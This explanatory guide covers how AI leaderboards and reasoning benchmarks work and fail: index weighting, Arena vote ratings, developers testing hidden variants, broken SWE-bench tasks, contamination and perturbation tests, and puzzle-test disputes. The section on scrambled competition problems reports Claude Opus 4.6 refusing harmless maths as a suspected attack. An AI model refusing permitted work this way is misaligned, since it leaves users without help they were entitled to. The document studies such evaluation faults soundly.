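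Equal weights are a reasonable choice for a general audience, but nothing about the models makes them correct. Half of the index covers coding and science, which the charity will never need help with. Only 5% depends on whether a model invents an answer when it doesn't know one, and a tenant who relies on an invented answer could lose their home.

At the same stated weight, a benchmark on which models' scores are widely spread generally has more influence on the ranking than one on which they bunch together. AA-Briefcase, for example, produces a rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points becomes 0.05 on this scale, which adds 0.75 points to the index at the benchmark's 15% weight. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, although the official weight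 would still be 15%.

A new version of the index can reorder models that have not changed. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, a copy of the version 4.0 ranking from 31 May 2026, listed Kimi K2.6 in tenth place with 54 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro further down. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 16 June, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 44 points and Kimi K2.6 had 43. The two lists may have used different settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a one-point lead means little. But Claude Opus 4.8 also dropped from 61 to 56, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

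Artificial Analysis at least runs every model under the same conditions, whereas developers choose the conditions for the scores they report themselves. Reiter (2025) reports that an outsider, Alejandro Cuadron, reran a coding benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than the company had published. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the procedure may have been defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

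### Votes turned into ratings

The leading voting site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking.

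Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a strength p, a positive number, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Arena calculates the model strengths that make the actual votes most probable. It then converts them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

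Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so strengths of 2.25, 1.5 and 1 fit the votes exactly, and each model is rated about 70 points above the next. A and C have not been compared directly, but the method predicts that A would win 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of the time. If a fourth model, D, has been compared only with C and won 60 of 100 votes, it gets the same rating as B. A table of plain win rates would wrongly put D ahead, at 60% to B's 50%, because B's votes also include those against the stronger model A.

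The prediction about A and C relies on transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This assumption can fail for real models. If A writes better poems and C writes better code, the winner and the ratings both depend on what visitors ask for. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, where prompts were longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* warned that scores might shift slightly. Arena also publishes rankings by occupation, and the one for legal and government prompts would be a better guide for the charity than the overall list.

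#### How much a lead is worth

LMArena released its ranking software with *Arena-Rank*, which includes ratings from July 2025 data. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1,061. That 63-point gap gives Pro a 59% chance of winning a vote between the two, so voters would prefer Flash's answer about two times in five.

The ratings also have margins of error, so Arena gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire 95% interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. In the July 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086, but it could have been anywhere from second to ninth among the ten models listed. First place was clear, but the order below it was largely uncertain.

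The number of votes per model matters too. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports tests of several rating methods on votes that researchers had held back. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. When the numbers differed, Glicko, a method from e-sports, was the most consistent. Arena began giving less weight to frequently seen models in July 2025. This widened the intervals and produced more ties, which are less misleading than a false order.

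### What voters reward

Even a perfectly calculated rating measures only what voters prefer. In 2024 users were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether the length and formatting of responses could explain this. It added both to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that the odds of winning depended on differences in style as well as strength, and the order of the models changed. Length had by far the largest effect, ahead of formatting such as headings and lists. A later version also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone.

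*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that people and model judges (language models that grade other models' answers) rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A tenant might well prefer a long, warm reply that gives the wrong deadline to a curt one that gives the right deadline, and a leaderboard voter who doesn't know the deadline can't mark the first reply down for the error.

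Developers can exploit such preferences. In April 2025 Meta submitted to Arena a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to please human judges and that differed from the version it released. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that it was tightening its own rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anyone who chose the released model because of that ranking was relying on a different model's score.

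Adjusting ratings for style helps, but it can overcorrect. A long answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful information, and a statistical adjustment for length can remove some of the credit it deserves. The effects of style also vary by task. Arena found that style worked differently in its ranking of search tools, so it went back to unadjusted ratings there while it studied the problem.

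### Picking the best of many

A developer can also raise its published score without making a model that voters like more. Suppose it enters ten identical copies of a model under different code names. The copies' ratings will differ by chance because different people vote on each one, so publishing only the highest rating tends to overstate the model's strength. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten ratings will be 1.54 standard errors above the model's true level on average. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors with two copies and 2.25 with fifty.

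In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that Arena let developers test unreleased variants privately, with no obligation to publish the results. Before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 variants on the site and Google had ten. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

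They also tried the method themselves by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins were about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11, so a gap that large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. At the same precision, entering ten identical copies and keeping the best score would add about 17 points, enough to move the tenth-placed model in the July 2025 list up to fifth.

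#### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. LMArena pointed out that this figure depended on how much the simulated variants differed in quality, which the researchers had chosen. Their paper is also inconsistent, since it elsewhere gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

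LMArena is right about the 100 points, and right that developers can legitimately use a test to find the best of several variants that really differ. In Cohere's second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap was probably real. New votes also reduce the effect of luck. If half of the votes behind a rating arrive after the developer has chosen a variant, the expected inflation halves. But developers and journalists announce rankings on launch day, when few or none of the new votes have come in.

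The two sides also disagreed about how much of the voting data went to open models, which anyone can download. LMArena said that the paper put the share at 8.8% and that the true share was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models released with only their weights (the tuned parameters), for a total of 38.6%.

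*The Leaderboard Illusion* also warns that developers can train on the prompts they collect from Arena. In its experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it is still reasonable to expect a model to do better on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

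#### What has changed since

Arena has fully adopted one of the five recommendations from Singh and colleagues, which was to publish a list of the models it retires. They had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, while the official list included only 47. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 still allows a developer to test many variants, withdraw them and keep the results private. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and no quota for removing open and closed models equally. Arena shows leading models more often than others, but it now corrects the ratings for this.

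Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, so a cautious buyer should ignore a preliminary rank. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies, including the developers whose models it ranks.

### Why OpenAI dropped its own benchmark

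Benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on voters' tastes, but they can go wrong in other ways. In SWE-bench, from 2023, a model is given a real bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source software projects and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes two sets of tests that the model does not see, one to check that the problem is gone and one to check that everything else still works.

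In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Many of the original tasks were vague or had tests that rejected good answers, so a model could look less capable than it was. This mattered to OpenAI because it used such scores in deciding how dangerous its models might be. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of announcements of new models.

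Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In another, the tests checked for three bugs, but the instructions described only one.

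The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because they were hard for its model. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes during training. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive for retiring it, because a contaminated benchmark can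 make OpenAI's rivals look better than they are. That may be so, but OpenAI also published examples from its own model.

In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in July. Besides tests that rejected correct fixes, this audit also found tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

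### The case for leaderboards

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made the strongest case that leaderboards are still worth reading, and he acknowledges their faults. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists the standard complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do in the world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning".

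Hardt's defence is that rankings hold up even when scores do not, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on his book describes a much harder test. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, as different from ImageNet as they could make it in everything except size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

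Rankings can be reliable even when scores are not, if a benchmark's faults affect all the models alike. Wrong labels and years of reuse may shift every score by ten points, but the shift cancels out when one model is compared with another. A researcher can therefore use quite a bad test to find out which of two designs is better. In Hardt's view, rankings are the main contribution of machine learning benchmarks to science, and the scores themselves matter much less.

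Public tests have settled arguments that experts could have continued for years. In 1987 the US defence research agency DARPA tested speech systems on a shared benchmark, and the most sophisticated AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones. The unwelcome result helped bring on a long decline in funding, according to Quanta Magazine. In 2012 a neural network beat its competitors on ImageNet by a wide margin and started the present boom. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that researchers in the field can try whatever they like and follow hardly any rules beyond having to beat the best existing score.

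#### Whether it holds for language models

In the ImageNot trial, every design was trained on the same data, but each language model developer chooses its own training text. One may have included thousands of problems that resemble a particular benchmark while another included none. Their models' scores would then differ partly because of the training text, and comparing the models would not remove this effect.

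Hardt's group has also addressed this problem with "train-before-test", which gives every model the same practice on a task before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) develops a version that needs no training examples. Two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models quite differently before practice, but their rankings largely agreed afterwards. Benchmarks whose rankings already agreed continued to agree.

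This restores the ranking, but the ranking now shows which model does best after equal preparation. That is useful to a researcher or a company planning to train a model further, but the charity will use its model as the vendor supplies it and cannot retrain most commercial models anyway. For a buyer like that, Hardt's argument justifies using several leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, but not reading much into a small gap on any one of them.

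### Estimating ability from many scores

An average treats 60% on an easy benchmark and 60% on a hard one as the same achievement. Latent-ability models avoid this by estimating a quantity that nobody observes directly, the ability behind the scores, together with the difficulty of each test. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take this approach, and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its Capabilities Index. The expected score of a model with ability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

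score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form, with the benchmark as the model's opponent.

Suppose that a = 1, and that an easy benchmark has difficulty 2 and a hard one has difficulty 5. One model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, and another scores 27% on the hard one. The formula gives both models an ability of 4, although their raw scores would put the first far ahead. The method can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and can track progress over years as old benchmarks saturate. It needs enough models tested on both benchmarks to estimate the difficulties, and it assumes that one kind of ability explains every score.

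In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tests a more elaborate approach that combines factor analysis with scaling laws. When researchers apply factor analysis to language models, the main "ability" they find tends to reflect little more than the model's size. Scaling laws use size to predict performance, but Kearns argues that methods based on them ignore measurement error and fit the particular benchmarks too closely. In his "structured capabilities" model, size influences several abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some error.

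Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models. It described the data more simply than ordinary factor models did, and the dominant factor that resembled model size disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the scaling-law method. This is a clear advance in explaining scores, but its practical use is more limited because a buyer comparing commercial models usually doesn't know how large they are.

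Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead use a language model to rate the demands of each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. They then work out how each AI model's success depends on those demands. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, this method predicted success on individual questions better than methods that used only the text, especially for types of task that the predictor had not been trained on.

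The charity could use the same idea on its past enquiries. Suppose it found that the model's drafts were misleading in 1% of simple cases and 15% of cases that combined several areas of law. It could then let the model draft the simple replies and leave the rest to its advisers, an arrangement that no overall score or rank would have suggested.

### Whether one number is enough

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, because any set of tasks is finite and somebody chose it for a purpose. They compare the attempt to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. On this view, no list of nine tests could measure what the name "Intelligence Index" implies.

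A single general factor accounts for most of the variation in capability scores, so a model that does well on nine varied tests will probably do well on a tenth. A buyer with thirty candidates can therefore use one overall score to rule out models that are far behind, though Artificial Analysis says that its index may not apply to every use.

A single total is not good enough for choosing among the leading models, whose scores are so close that their order can depend on the weights, the version or a few hundred votes. A total also hides variation that the general factor does not explain, including differences that matter to a specialised buyer. Mistral Large 4, for example, scored three times as high on knowledge work as on science. The general factor does not cover conduct either.

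Raji and colleagues are therefore right about the label, but their argument doesn't make the total score useless. A category score for work like the buyer's own is nearly always a better guide, and most leaderboards make these scores easy to find.

### Questions to put to a published score

- **What did the model have to do?** A vote for the nicer answer and a passed software test are evidence of different things. If neither resembles the job in question, look for a category that does.
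- **Is it the same model?** Check the exact version, the reasoning setting and any extra software. A score at the maximum setting says little about a cheaper one, and a developer may have entered a special version, as Meta did.
- **Who ran the test, and who pays them?** An outsider's result under equal conditions is worth more than a developer's own. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score on an internal benchmark that nobody outside the company can check.
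- **How many attempts came before this one?** If the developer tested ten similar variants and published the best, subtract about one and a half standard errors.
- **Is the lead larger than the margin of error?** If it is, convert it into something concrete. A lead of 63 Arena points means winning 59 votes in 100.
- **Could the model have seen the answers?** The risk is highest for old, public test items. A sudden rise in scores on a benchmark with known faults is a bad sign.
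- **Has anyone checked the test itself?** Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail: what reviewers found, which hidden requirements the tests contain, how the makers limited leaks, and a second score on the cleaner items. OpenAI's two audits fall short of this, because the company did not publish its verdict on each task.
- **Would the order survive different weights?** Anyone with the category scores and a spreadsheet can find out in ten minutes.
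- **Could it change the decision?** A high rank might reasonably take the charity's trustees from 70% to 80% sure that the model is good, and they would still need to run their own test.

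## Testing reasoning

A test of reasoning has to separate working something out from recall and from artefacts, which are results that the test itself produces. For example, a tenant might tell the charity that a notice dated 3 March gives them 28 days to leave, and the model might reply that the time runs out on 31 March. The model may have counted the days, or it may have seen the same example on a housing website during training. If a scoring program marks the reply wrong, the reason might only be that the program accepts only "31/03".

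*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, because novelty distinguishes reasoning from memory. An evaluator applying this definition could change the date to 17 March and check whether the model answers 14 April. Many tests for recall use more elaborate versions of this change.

### What each kind of item isolates

A typical item for any of the five kinds of reasoning in Peng and colleagues' survey also demands something else.

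| Kind of reasoning | What a typical item isolates | What else it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Drawing a conclusion from stated premises | Close reading, and ignoring outside knowledge |
| Mathematical | Choosing the right operations and their order | Reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic |
| Commonsense | Applying everyday knowledge to a situation | The knowledge itself, which varies between cultures |
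| Multi-hop | Linking several facts in a chain | Knowing or finding every fact in the chain |
| Structured data | Combining entries from a table or database | Understanding the format, and sometimes writing a database query |

One logic item listed by Peng and colleagues has four premises: Lily is a swan, Lily is white, Bernhard is green, and Greg is a swan. The model must then say what colour Greg is. The expected answer is white, which a model could give just by knowing that swans are usually white. If Lily were purple, the model would have to use the premises to get the expected answer.

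A model can reason well and still fail a multi-hop test because it lacks a fact. Each question in HotpotQA, for example, draws on several documents, and a study cited by Peng and colleagues found that wrong facts were the most important cause of ChatGPT's failures on it. An evaluator can check for this by putting the facts in the prompt and seeing whether the model then answers correctly.

### New questions matched to old ones

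The most direct test for contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8K with a new test called GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model, and other people solved each one without seeing the answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a further audit, they chose 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

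A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K suggests contamination only if the new problems are no harder, so several checks compared the two sets. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

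Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of 2024 hardly dropped, and even a contaminated model could solve problems it had never seen. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved over half of it.

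Leading models might have avoided a drop because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

GSM1k was expensive to make and won't stay uncontaminated. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025, after which newer models could train on it. The charity receives new questions from tenants every week, so it can test for contamination at little expense by comparing performance on enquiries that arrived before and after the model's training ended, provided that the two sets are about equally hard.

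### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Perturbation tests change an existing question in ways that should not affect its difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10. For another set, called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that does not affect the answer.

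In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
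|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. People still quote this conclusion, but it has not held up well, even for the models of 2024.

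Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to GPT-4o's score, and many of the other drops in score may be due to chance. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as a case study in weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original 100 problems as exact, although a score of 88% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about six points either way. In a later appendix, they accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

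Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models' performance changed significantly. Half of these cases were accounted for by the larger numbers in the new versions, which make the arithmetic harder. A model could therefore do worse on these problems without reasoning any differently.

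The drop in scores when irrelevant clauses are added is too large to be chance, but some of the clauses may not have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post, reports a March 2026 rerun with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o current in 2024. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses. The models did about as badly as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and classified them as irrelevant in only 117 of the 945 questions. On those 117, scores fell by at most two points, which chance could explain. One rejected clause said that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers, which could change the total.

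GPT-4o had not changed since 2024, so its recovery must have come from the questions. However, GPT-5.5 may find a clause ambiguous for the same reason that it misleads another model, so the filter may have removed real failures along with bad questions. When a second model judged the clauses, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drop still disappeared, which is reassuring. People should still have judged the clauses. o1-mini's answer about the kiwis was wrong on any sensible reading of the question.

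#### Stranger changes

Later perturbation tests use harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and scrambles the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing every word or writing the problem in a zigzag. The prompt includes instructions for undoing most of the changes. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some smaller open models.

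Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attack. An evaluator who saw only the total score would have concluded that Claude reasons about as badly as a model with 7 billion parameters. Evaluators should therefore report refusals and unfinished answers separately.

### Competitions held after training

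A competition provides new problems along with human results for comparison. If it takes place after a model's training ends, the model cannot have memorised the answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people did better on the AIME in 2025 than in 2024, while models did worse. This suggests the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data.

The evidence is only suggestive. Each year's AIME has 30 problems across its two papers, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points, and different students enter each year. Competition problems often resemble earlier ones, so a model that can't have memorised the answers to a new contest may still have learned the methods. The comparison is most reliable when several contests give similar results.

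### Puzzles of rising difficulty

A program can generate puzzles that nobody has seen before and make them harder one step at a time. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests whether models can tell if any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A model that answers "yes" too often can score deceptively well, so it must also give a working combination with each "yes", which a program can check. One of the models often ran out of space before finishing, even on puzzles of moderate size.

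#### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about puzzle tests involved problems with both the scoring and the space allowed for answers. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four kinds of puzzle to test "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with versions that skip this step.

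The most familiar puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging blocks. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and a simulator checked every move.

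On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and neither kind solved any of the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models solved none, those models began to write less working, although they had plenty of space left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

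*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied to the original paper within weeks. Its human author thanks the language model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". The reply objects that some puzzles had solutions too long to write out, that others had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. It ends by questioning whether such tests can "distinguish reasoning from typing".

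The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it applies only to the larger versions of one puzzle, the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all of these, and six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that size. A model's failure to solve an impossible puzzle is not evidence about its reasoning.

The objection about length is partly right. At roughly eight tokens a move, a 13-disk tower takes more than 65,000 tokens, so no model could have written the answer. But a 10-disk tower takes only about 8,000, and swapping ten red checkers with ten blue ones takes 120 moves. The reply suggests that models have some awareness of their limits, which could explain why they gave up early on a tall tower but doesn't explain well why they failed at checkers.

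Counting moves also makes the collapse look more dramatic than it may have been. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would complete a seven-disk tower in 88% of attempts, a ten-disk tower in 36% and a 13-disk tower almost never. On a graph of completed puzzles, this would look like a sudden failure of reasoning, although the model is as accurate on each move of a large puzzle as it is on each move of a small one.

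The reply recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a short program that prints the moves. The model would then not have to write out every move, but it could recall the program instead of working out a solution, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks. A puzzle with unfamiliar rules and a short solution would avoid both problems.

The results show only that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures in text, and that extra working helped them most on problems of medium difficulty. This does not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. Anyone who runs a similar test should confirm that each puzzle has a solution, count unfinished answers separately and report accuracy per move as well as per puzzle.

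### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, so it rejects an argument that is fluent but faulty. If the problem was previously unsolved, contamination is hardly a worry either, because the training data contained no proof to memorise.

In October 2026, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of efficient computation, and OpenAI released the proof and a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is intractable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Results like these make it hard to maintain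 that language models only match patterns from their training data, unless pattern matching is defined broadly enough to include most of what mathematicians do.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because the model may have had the right idea but written it badly in Lean.

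The wording of a problem affects how models perform even in advanced mathematics. *FormInv* (2026) restated theorems in different ways and tested nine models on them. The models were 86% to 96% accurate on easier theorems. On harder ones from a formal library, accuracy fell to between 38% and 81%, and the models became less consistent across wordings. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were the most consistent on the harder theorems.

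### The ceiling and the floor

A proof of a famous conjecture is evidence of a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do at least once. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure a model's floor, which is what it does right every time.

The benchmark consists of new questions modelled on embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark includes a question only if at least one leading model got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people got it right. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. In the main results, 18 models tried every question six times.

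The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

| Model | Single tries | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
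| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The stricter measure magnifies small differences. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 tries at a family is right 96% of the time, but it scores only a third on that family, because four tries drawn from the six at the question it missed will usually include the mistake. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can help only with questions that a model sometimes gets right.

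Recall still causes some mistakes. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed. Small models also make mistakes when following simple written procedures, much as the models did in Apple's puzzles. The smallest, fastest models made 111 of the 132 mistakes of this kind.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that trip models up, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often a leading model fails at everyday questions. It is also not evidence that models do worse than people. People working without a calculator or other tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on single tries, and nobody tested whether a person could get 16 out of 16.

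Misreading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning helped little with those. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If tenants send photographs of their eviction notices, the charity should test photographs separately, at the effort setting it plans to use.

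#### Which figure a decision needs

A model's ceiling, the best result it can reach over many attempts, matters when one success is enough and somebody can recognise it. A mathematician who checks proofs with Lean can let a model fail 99 times and keep the hundredth attempt. A government that wants to know whether a model could help an attacker also needs to know the ceiling, because attackers can try again.

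The floor matters when nobody will check the answers, or when one mistake spoils a long job. For a company that lets a model process invoices overnight, it matters much more than whether the model can prove theorems. Refusals should count as failures in this case, because a person still has to process the invoice. Counting refusals, unfinished answers and technical errors as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The higher score is a fairer measure of the model's reasoning, but the company should use the lower one.

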